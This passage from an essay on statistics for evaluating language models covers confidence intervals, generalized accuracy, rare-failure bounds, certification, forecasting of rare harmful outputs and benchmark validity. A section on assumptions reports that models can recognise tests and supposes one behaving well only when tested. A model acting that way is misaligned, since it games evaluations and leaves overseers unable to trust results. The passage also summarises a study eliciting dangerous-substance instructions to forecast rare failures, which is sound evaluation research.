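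Koplenig seems right about languages as a whole, since nobody can list the contents of Evert's library or say how often each item should count. But he allows significance tests in one case, when researchers draw a random sample from a large corpus and generalise only to that corpus. This exception is useful for testing language models because a log of real prompts is a large corpus.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

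In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report that separates two claims testers often run together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on all potential questions like them. If p_i is the probability that the model answers question i correctly on a single run, then

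benchmark accuracy = average of p_i over the n questions in the benchmark

generalized accuracy = average of p_i over the population of similar questions

The difference affects the margin of error. Let B be the variance of p_i between questions, and let W be the average variance within a question, from one run to the next. If the tester runs each question K times and averages the results, the squared standard errors are

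benchmark accuracy: W / (nK)

generalized accuracy: B / n + W / (nK)

Only the second formula has the term B / n, which reflects the luck of which questions ended up in the benchmark.

On a benchmark of 100 questions with B = 0.10 and W = 0.05, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 82 per cent, one run per question gives a 95 per cent margin of ±4.4 points for benchmark accuracy and ±7.6 for generalized accuracy. Ten runs reduce these to ±1.4 and ±6.4. No number of runs can bring the margin for generalized accuracy below ±6.2, because repeating a question gives no information about other questions. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) warns that a single run per question leaves a large variance, which is true of benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, extra questions usually help more than extra runs.

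With one run per question, the ordinary formula at the start of this section also gives ±7.6. This margin is therefore suitable for generalized accuracy, if the questions are random draws, but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

### Two models that differ on one measure only

Suppose a tester runs models A and B ten times on each of 100 questions, and each model gives the same verdict on a question every time:

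| | B always right | B always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A always right** | 70 | 12 |
| **A always wrong** | 5 | 13 |

Model A scores 82 per cent on a 100-question benchmark, and model B scores 75 per cent. Because neither model's results vary between runs, A is almost certainly better on these 100 questions.

To compare generalized accuracy, the tester has to consider how the result might change with another 100 questions. The models differ on 17 questions: A alone is right on 12, and B alone is right on 5. If the two were equally good across the population of questions, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 14 per cent of the time, as it would with 17 tosses of a fair coin. The 95 per cent interval for A's lead is 7 ± 8 points, which includes zero.

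A buyer who will use the model on exactly these 100 questions should choose A, but a buyer who treats them as a sample of future work has only weak evidence for A. Running the same questions more times wouldn't strengthen that evidence. NIST notes that real pairs of models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that AI testers seldom use. A simple version starts from the formula of item response theory and adds an assumption about the questions:

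log(p / (1 − p)) = θ_m + β_i, with β_i drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

The model's ability θ_m is a fixed effect and the question's easiness β_i is a random effect, which is why the method is called "mixed". The tester estimates θ_m and σ² from the results, then averages p over the whole distribution of β_i to get generalized accuracy. This can differ from the model's accuracy on a question of average difficulty. With θ_m = 2 and σ = 2, for example, the model has an 88 per cent chance of answering such a question correctly, but its generalized accuracy is about 78 per cent.

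Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, and the narrower interval may be wrong if the β_i aren't close to normally distributed or if a question that is easy for one model is hard for another. Testers can check some of this against the data, but they can't check whether the questions are random draws, because they have no results for questions that nobody wrote.

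The analysis also found that the difficulty of GPQA-Diamond's questions for the 22 models was only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. On each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. Results for word problems about small tables were fairly consistent on each question but varied a lot between questions, while the pattern was reversed for judging whether arguments were logically valid. A user who repeats a question therefore has more reason to expect a different answer in the logic task, even though the average scores are about the same.

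### Small and clustered benchmarks

Even with random draws, the usual interval can fail when there are few questions. If the chatbot passes all of 20 randomly chosen prompts, then q = 1 and the formula gives 100 ± 0 per cent, as if 20 passes had ruled out any failure. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

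[q + z²/2n ± z · √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 passes out of 20, this runs from 84 to 100 per cent. (Claims that failures are very rare need far more than 20 passes.)

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true value 92.5 per cent of the time, a fairly small shortfall, but it did much worse with 3 or 10 questions. Bayesian intervals, which update a prior assumption about the accuracy with the results, performed well. They had some advantage because the simulations drew the true accuracy from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, but when the researchers changed that distribution, Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

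Questions that come in groups cause a bigger problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The usual confidence interval was about as wide in both cases, so on the 10-template sets it contained the right score only about half the time.

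Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If V questions share each source, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two questions from the same source, then n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (V − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so the 100 problems from 10 templates were worth about 13. Groups can matter much less than this. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified all come from 12 software projects, but for a typical system ρ was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects was still costly, and gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

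### Usage logs as a source of weights

An organisation that runs a chatbot can get a defined population of prompts from its own records. If it draws prompts at random from last month's log, each kind of request appears in the sample roughly as often as users made it, so nobody has to choose weights for the test cases. The confidence interval then has a clear meaning because it applies to last month's prompts.

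The hospital cares more about next month, though. Suppose the log contains three kinds of request:

| Request | Share of log | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 80% | 98% |
| Summaries of letters | 19% | 90% |
| Urgent symptoms | 1% | 60% |

The overall pass rate is 0.80 × 98 + 0.19 × 90 + 0.01 × 60 = 96.1 per cent. If the shares change to 60, 35 and 5 per cent during a flu epidemic, the rate falls to 93.3 per cent, although the chatbot handles each kind of request as well as before. A margin of error calculated from the log doesn't allow for such a shift.

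A new model can itself shift what users ask. People who find that the chatbot summarises letters well will send it more letters, and people who tried something once and got a useless answer may have stopped asking. Longer conversations add another difficulty, because the user's second message in the log is a reply to what the old model wrote. A new model would have written something else, and the user might then have asked a different question.

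Outsiders usually can't draw from the log, because the messages contain names and diagnoses that the hospital has good reason to keep private. If the hospital publishes only messages from patients who consent, or removes the sensitive ones, what remains may no longer represent what people ask. Koplenig's remark about recorded conversations also applies here, because people who know that strangers will read their messages may leave things out.

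How often a type of request occurs is also a poor guide to how much it matters. If the pass rate for urgent symptoms fell from 60 to 30 per cent, the overall pass rate would drop by only 0.3 points, to 95.8 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about 10 urgent ones. If 6 of them passed, the Wilson interval for urgent requests would run from 31 to 83 per cent, which is of little use to a hospital deciding whether the chatbot is safe.

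The hospital can deal with part of this by sampling each kind of request separately. It might draw 300 prompts of each kind, report the three pass rates, and use each kind's share of the log only to calculate the overall pass rate. With 300 urgent prompts, the margin at a pass rate of 60 per cent would be about 5.5 points. The hospital may need several years of logs to find 300 urgent prompts, and some of the worst situations may never have come up. Somebody at the hospital also has to decide how many failed appointments are as bad as one missed heart attack, because that can't be worked out from the log.

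### Whether "questions similar to these" are a population

Defining a population of questions requires a rule for which questions belong to it and how much each one counts. The description "questions similar to these" doesn't specify either. Two testers could read the same benchmark of school science questions and disagree about whether a question about vaccines, or one in Spanish, is similar enough. Even if they agreed on the list, one might weight every topic equally and the other might weight topics by their share of the curriculum.

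Sometimes a benchmark's population of questions can be defined better. When a program fills templates at random, as in the mango lists, the program defines the population. When people write the questions, the best candidate is all the questions that the same writers would produce under the same instructions and checks. *Statistical inferences* quotes a textbook that defines a population in this way, as everything that would result from repeating the same process indefinitely.

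Unlike the gigantic library, this population can be tested by having the writers produce a second batch and checking whether a model's score on it is as close to the first score as the two margins of error predict. If the scores are much further apart than that, the first batch was not a random sample of the writers' output, or the process changed in the meantime. Generalized accuracy can therefore have a definite meaning for hand-written questions when the writers document their process well enough to repeat it.

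For most benchmarks, nobody has tried to define the population of prompts that the questions represent. A confidence interval for generalized accuracy therefore indicates how much the score would vary if the questions were random draws from some unspecified population. The interval is still more informative than a bare score, because a lead that could easily come from chance in the selection of questions is weak evidence even under the generous assumption of random sampling. But the interval doesn't support claims about the prompts that users send, which come from a different process.

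A second batch from the same writers would also share their habits. To learn how much those habits matter, a tester needs benchmarks from several teams, because a benchmark from one team is a single cluster, however many questions it contains. In one extreme test, Qiu drew 40 coding tasks from a single software project and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects. With only one project to resample, none of the resulting intervals contained the system's score on the full benchmark.

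## How many passed tests a reliability claim needs

Suppose the hospital tests n messages drawn independently and at random from everything its patients will send, and every response passes. The chatbot may never fail, or it may fail so rarely that none of the n messages happened to trigger a failure.

If the chatbot fails on a share p of all messages, the probability that n random messages all pass is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

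(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

After n passes and no failures, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, the test would have turned up at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. The approximation relies on ln(1 − p) being very close to −p when p is small.

If every test passes, 3,000 tests support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, and about three million support a claim that it is below one in a million. One failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a hospital that saw one failure would need to test roughly 4,700 messages to support the 0.1 per cent claim.

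The same calculation works for running time. To support Sifakis's figure of 10^-8 failures per hour by testing alone, engineers would have to run a critical system without a failure for 3/10^-8 = 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years.

### Why nobody can test flight software for long enough

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software in aircraft and other machines that lives depend on. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a failure probability of 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10^10 hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies side by side would cut the wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

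Programmers also fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli asked whether the trend in failure rates after each repair could replace some of the testing. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

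Frequent faults show up early in testing, which leaves the rare ones. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates this with a command and control system. By its 40th failure, testers had run it for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th, they had run it for 70 times the (now longer) mean. The paper also mentions data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

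A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can rule that out only by running the repaired program for a long time. This is a bigger problem for language models, because retraining can change the response to any prompt.

In other ways, a chatbot is easier to test than a flight controller. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their target drops to 1.3 years. A company can likewise run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, so it can feasibly produce three million responses.

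Checking three million responses by hand, at half a minute each, would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of one person's work. If a model judge checks them first, catching 95 per cent of failures and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of good responses, people have to read only about 150,000 responses, which takes 1,250 hours. If none of those is a real failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises only slightly, from 1 in a million to 1.05 in a million (1/0.95). But this assumes that the judge also catches 95 per cent of the very rare failures, and the tester has no examples of those to try it on.

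### Guarantees over a declared set of prompts

The bound requires random draws from a defined population, which a program that generates prompts can supply. Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois has developed this idea into a method it calls certification. The tester writes a program that generates prompts with definite probabilities, draws n prompts from it independently, checks the responses, and reports an interval for the model's accuracy on everything the program could generate.

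The guarantee is a probability because a claim about every prompt would almost certainly be false. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* that attackers can always find some prompt that gets a biased response.

The group uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution and remains valid for small samples. If k of n responses are correct, its lower end p_L and upper end p_U satisfy

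probability of k or more correct, if the accuracy is p_L = 0.025

probability of k or fewer correct, if the accuracy is p_U = 0.025

When all n responses are correct, the upper end is 1 and the first equation becomes p_L^n = 0.025. This is the same calculation as for the 3/n bound, but with 2.5 per cent instead of 5 because the interval allows for error on both sides. For 250 correct answers out of 250, the interval is 98.5 to 100 per cent.

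In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (2024), Chaudhary, Jain and Singh applied the method to medical questions. One of their programs generates questions about which drug treats disease B but is unsuitable for people with disease A. It picks a drug and two diseases that fit the question from a medical database, chooses one of several question templates, varies the names, and adds background text on all three. The prompt lists possible answers, only one of which is correct, so software can check the response by matching text. The program can produce far too many prompts to list, but the researchers needed only 250. If a model answered 225 of those correctly, the interval would run from about 86 to 93 per cent.

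They wrote nine such programs for medicine and another 50 that ask about chains of facts from Wikipedia. In a second version of each, they shuffled the background passages and added irrelevant ones that could mislead the model. These are the average intervals for two of the models they tested, both now superseded:

| Model | Questions | Plain prompts | With shuffling and misleading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
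| GPT-4o | Medicine | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| GPT-4o | Wikipedia | 80–89% | 62–74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Medicine | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Wikipedia | 80–89% | 64–75% |

GPT-4o's two medical intervals don't overlap, yet both can be right because they describe different sets of prompts. The first was a sound guarantee about plain prompts, but it didn't show what effect a few misleading passages would have.

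More generally, suppose that a share w of the questions doctors really ask follows the declared distribution, and that the model's accuracy on that distribution is at least 97 per cent. Nothing is known about the other questions, so all of those answers could be wrong or all could be right:

0.97w ≤ accuracy in use ≤ 1

If w is 0.3, the model's accuracy in use could be anywhere from 29 to 100 per cent. More samples from the declared distribution would hardly narrow that range. The hospital would have to extend the program to cover more of what doctors ask, or find out how much it already covers.

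The 95 per cent confidence also applies to each interval separately. With 59 programs per model, up to about three of the intervals could be expected to miss the true accuracy.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for writing such prompt distributions, so that other people can inspect and change them. The paper reports with 95 per cent confidence that a small model, Qwen-3 4B, has at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under one set of hostile prompts. A milder set would give a lower figure.

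For a single prompt, *BEAVER* (2025) calculates bounds on what a model could generate instead of sampling its responses. To extend the result to a distribution of prompts, it still has to sample prompts and report a Clopper-Pearson interval.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Certification doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to support a claim about rare failures. When harmful responses are very rare, a sample will usually contain none, so the interval estimate of their frequency starts at zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that gets a more informative but still rigorous lower bound by steering the model's word choice towards harmful responses.

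Testers can also choose prompts on which the model is more likely to fail, then correct their estimate for that choice. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues tried this in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (2025), using a small model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. With 200 tests, random sampling found about 22 errors. A method that favoured reviews on which the model was unsure found about 76, and estimated the overall accuracy nearly as well. But the model was wrong on 11 per cent of the reviews, so this is little evidence about how well the method works for failures that occur once in a million prompts.

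Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none occurred. A single refusal of a dangerous request doesn't show whether the model would refuse every time or comply once in 3,000 attempts. The researchers define a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. For a particular harmful answer, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, without waiting for the model to produce the answer.

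They convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test, plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the highest score in a much larger set of prompts. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of data, though not all.

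If the line is straight, −ln p for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which it halves:

| Prompts | −ln p for the most dangerous one | Chance that it elicits the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A tester who ran each of 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. But the forecast based on the scores would be that at least one of 100,000 prompts produces a failure about once in every seven attempts.

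To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. For four Claude models from 2024 or earlier, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability that the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would get the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 per cent of the time.

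Some forecasts were much further off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts this rough may be good enough to help a developer decide which behaviours to worry about, but they are far too rough to certify a failure rate.

Harm can also build up even if no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance that at least one elicits it is about 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 prompts.

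The method extrapolates the rest of the tail from the top ten scores. If one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that works in a completely different way, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably not include it. The tester also has to specify the behaviour in advance, whereas a Good-Turing estimate allows for types of failure that nobody has thought of. The forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while a popular chatbot receives billions of messages.

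### Assumptions that fail in use

The 3/n bound, the certificates and the forecasts all assume that testing resembles use. For a chatbot, this can go wrong in several ways.

The tests may not be independent. Suppose the hospital's 3,000 passes came from 300 templates with ten variants each. If variants of a template succeed and fail together as strongly as in Qiu's mathematics problems, the passes provide only as much evidence as about 390 independent ones. The bound then rises from 0.1 to about 0.8 per cent.

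The model or its users may change after testing. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states that its certificates hold only if the model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and distribution of prompts all stay the same after certification. Companies change the first three at will, and nobody controls which prompts users send.

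Even the same questions can produce worse results when they are presented differently. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions, presenting the possible answers over several turns of a conversation instead of all at once. This reduced accuracy and the models' ability to hold back from wrong suggestions by an average of up to 30 per cent. Patients rarely present their problem as a complete exam question, so answering every such question correctly may overstate how well the chatbot will do with patients.

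Some users may deliberately look for failures. A failure rate of one in a million applies to ordinary messages, but an attacker rewrites a request until it works and can then publish the wording for others to copy. How often random prompts fail is almost irrelevant to how long this takes. Jones and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt to the model's responses, and any bound based on random sampling excludes them too.

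The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Since 2025, researchers have found that leading models can often distinguish test scenarios from real use, and developers have reported cases where a model's written reasoning included a comment that the situation looked like a test. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but a tester who sees only passes can't tell whether it did.

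Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well on those. Only 300 of the 3,000 passes then provide information about normal use, and the bound on its failure rate rises to 1 per cent. If it recognises all the tests, the passes provide no such information, however many there are. Flight controllers and vaccines don't raise this problem, so the older theory of testing doesn't correct for it. Testers can make tests harder to recognise, for instance by copying real conversations, or examine the model's behaviour in real use.

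### What would count as a mile for a chatbot

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from driverless cars. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The comparison works because a mile is a unit of exposure, an injury crash is a countable failure, and human drivers provide a baseline. Sifakis's complaint about simulated miles doesn't apply, since these cars drove on real roads in traffic. The record is weaker evidence about rarer events. If some kind of accident had never happened in 270 million miles, the 3/n bound would show only that it occurs less often than about once in 90 million miles.

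The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, so a count of injury crashes would leave out these incidents.

A conversation or a completed task might be a better unit of exposure for a chatbot than a message, because one patient may ask in a single message what another asks in ten. Failures are harder to count than exposure. A crash leaves damage and usually a report, but a patient who reads the wrong month for a scan in a fluent summary may miss the appointment and never learn why. Complaints therefore undercount failures, and probably miss the most convincing mistakes most often.

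A narrower definition can solve part of this. The hospital could treat each summarised letter as one unit and count a failure whenever the summary gives a phone number that isn't in the letter, which a program can check for every summary. At 500 letters a day, six days without a failure would support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, but supporting a rate below one in a million would take 16 years without a failure. Nurses would have to read a random sample of summaries to find missing warnings, and the hospital would need to agree on what counts as missing.

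Staff who summarise letters also make mistakes, and their error rate would be the baseline. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that a moderately dependable surgical robot could still reduce risk, because human surgeons are known to fail fairly often. A hospital that compares its chatbot with its staff may therefore need thousands of observations rather than billions.

Evidence from real use can't replace testing before release, because patients bear the risk while it is collected. But it includes the messages people actually send, and it avoids the problem of a model behaving differently when it detects a test.

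### Measuring the reliability of agents

Researchers have begun to measure reliability separately from accuracy for AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and 12 measures of reliability. The measures fall into four groups: whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with rewording and technical faults, whether it can predict its own failures, and how much harm its failures do.

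The Princeton researchers ran each task five times. Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 70 per cent. The first always fails the same 30 per cent of tasks, so it passes all five runs on the remaining 70 per cent. The second has a 70 per cent chance of passing each run of any task, so it passes all five runs on only about 17 per cent of tasks (0.7^5). A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do the same with the second, which may fail on any task.

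Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. The agents often handled technical faults well but failed when someone reworded an instruction. In a customer-service benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and stronger models have come out since.

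Errors in the benchmarks also affected the results. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores improved for nearly all the agents.

Five runs per task are enough to identify an agent whose results often vary, but not to establish that a task is safe to hand over to an agent. Even if an agent passes all five, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

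## What benchmark success supports

When a developer announces that a model scored 90 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, most readers take the score to mean that the model is good at mathematics, perhaps that it can reason, and sometimes that a company could trust it with its accounts. Each conclusion goes further than the last and depends on something the score doesn't establish.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a method from psychological testing to bring these dependencies into the open. They write the inference as

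M ∧ A → I

where M is the measured score, A is a set of assumptions and I is the conclusion. The tester states the conclusion she wants, lists the assumptions it needs, looks for evidence for and against each one, and then narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence. For a language model, the usual chain of conclusions looks like this:

| Claim | Extra premise | What can make the premise false |
|---|---|---|
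| The model gets these items right | The answer key and the scoring are correct | Wrong keys, faulty code tests, biased judges |
| It would do as well on similar items | The items are a fair sample of a defined population, and the model hasn't trained on them | Hand-picked or leaked questions |
| It has the ability the benchmark is named after | Success requires that ability and little else | Vague definitions, shortcuts, effects of the answer format |
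| It understands, or is generally intelligent | Nothing without understanding could succeed so widely | Kinds of error that people don't make; arguments that behaviour can't reveal understanding |
| People can rely on it | Use resembles the test, and failures are rare and mild enough | Different prompts or software; rare or costly failures |

A tester can argue directly from a model's ability to its reliability, without claiming that it understands anything. An aircraft's flight controller, for example, is reliable without understanding. Understanding would help because it gives a reason to expect sensible behaviour in situations nobody tested. Without the claim about understanding, the argument still has four premises. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only about 66 per cent (0.9^4).

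### Training on the test questions

The step to similar items, which NIST calls generalized accuracy, fails if the model has already trained on the questions. Suppose a share c of a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data and the model answers all of those correctly. If its accuracy on unseen questions is a, its score is

s = c + (1 − c)a

Suppose 30 per cent of a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 60 per cent of the rest. It scores 72 per cent. On 1,000 questions the margin of error is about 3 points, so the confidence interval excludes the true figure of 60. A larger benchmark with the same share of leaked questions would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

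*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) collects measurements of this effect in older models. GPT-4 correctly answered 65 per cent of the physics questions in the public, fixed part of a science benchmark, but 26 per cent in a part newly generated by a program. Differences between the two sets of questions could explain some of that gap. In another study, GPT-4 had learned five of seven public datasets well enough to reproduce their statistical patterns. A model can also benefit from examples of the same type as the test questions, because they teach it the format. Fodor puts that benefit at about 20 percentage points for the GPT-3 series.

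A low score on new questions doesn't prove that the old scores were inflated. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent benchmark, kept out of training data by its designers, on which leading models answered 10 per cent of the questions correctly and human experts 90 per cent. But the questions may have been of a kind that models do badly on. A better check is to write new questions to the same specification as the old ones. When researchers did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, scores dropped substantially, according to Bean and colleagues.

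A benchmark can lose its value without anyone cheating. If developers try twenty training methods and keep whichever raises the score most, the model gradually fits that benchmark. Fodor compares this to coaching for an intelligence test, which raises the score but makes it a worse predictor of performance on other tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka are less pessimistic. They write that reusing a test set in this way doesn't always invalidate the result, though it can greatly increase the number of questions needed for a reliable estimate.

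Benchmark designers can hold some questions back, generate new ones with a program, or add a canary string, which is unique text that makes the benchmark easier to find in training data. They can also use problems that nobody has solved yet, since no training data can contain the answers.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name promises

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is said to measure. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78 per cent came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. Only 53 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of validity, and fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. (The review covers articles from leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks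 that companies released without peer review. The reviewers' own judgments also agreed only moderately, at about 0.52 on a chance-corrected scale.)

In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. The GSM8K paper states what the benchmark measures, uses original problems, and gives its model a calculator because arithmetic mistakes could hide good reasoning. The reviewers are more doubtful about using GSM8K as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and the score doesn't separate the two.

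Researchers can partly check what benchmarks measure without settling any definitions. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and the order should differ more between benchmarks that measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and applied both checks to the 48 that gave usable rankings.

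Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias, the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was frequently close to zero or negative. A good result on one bias benchmark therefore gives little reason to expect a good result on another. Because "bias" may cover several traits that don't occur together, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

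Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are named for. BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, includes questions such as which of two people is strong, given only that Maria and John both go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick John because of a stereotype or because of poor reasoning. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In another test, the model predicts people's incomes from details such as race, sex and education, and scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. A model whose predictions reflect real income gaps more accurately may therefore look more biased.

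Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks and found that a shared answer format (multiple choice, exact match or a model judge) predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. So a model that does well on three multiple-choice tests of refusal may do so partly because it is good at multiple choice.

### What the scores do predict

In the same data, model rankings on tests of knowledge, reasoning and comprehension agreed strongly, and tests of different abilities agreed about as well as tests of the same ability. This undermines any claim that a model is good at reasoning in particular, but it supports the broader claim that some models are more capable than others over a wide range of tasks, since a fluke or a leak on one benchmark would not put the models in the same order on all the rest.

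How much it supports that claim depends on which models are compared. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. In a group that runs from toddlers to adults, shoe size predicts reading ability well, but it doesn't show which of two adults reads better. Similarly, a benchmark that predicts ability well across a wide range of models is probably little help to a buyer choosing between two leading ones.

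*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. It used factor analysis, a method psychologists use to study intelligence, to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The standard form of the method found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks had in common. Model size explained about 47 per cent of the variation in that factor. Kearns concludes that this apparent general ability is really a stand-in for size. That seems too strong, because size may be what gives a model its general ability, and size left more than half of the factor's variation unexplained.

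When Kearns included model size in the analysis, the dominant factor split into three main ones. The tasks most closely tied to them involved simple counting and parsing, judgments such as spotting sarcasm, and keeping track of several steps. He then hid one task at a time and used these factors to predict how models would score on it. His predictions were more accurate than those based on size alone for all 19 tasks, with an average squared error about a third as large. They were also more accurate on average than those of an existing method that summarises benchmark scores, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Scores on some tasks therefore help predict scores on others, as the ability profiles of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest. However, this is a fairly easy test, because all 19 tasks come from the same benchmark and share features such as multiple-choice scoring.

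Some results are useful regardless of how the model would do on other problems. If a mathematician wants a theorem proved and several Lean kernels accept the model's proof of the correct statement, she has what she wanted. The same is true of someone who needed a program and received one that works. Leaked answers are also unlikely to explain a result when nobody had solved the problem before, as with the AI-written, Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Breitner describes.

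Machine-checked proofs also answer one of Fodor's objections. He complained in early 2025 that FrontierMath, a leading mathematics benchmark, scored only the final number, so a model might reach it by clever guessing. In a machine-checked proof, the proof assistant's kernel checks every step. Fodor's broader conclusion, that models learn superficial heuristics and not the structure of a problem, looks much weaker for mathematics than it did when he wrote it. But a tester can't estimate a model's success rate from a famous proof without knowing about all the problems the model attempted, including the ones it failed to solve.

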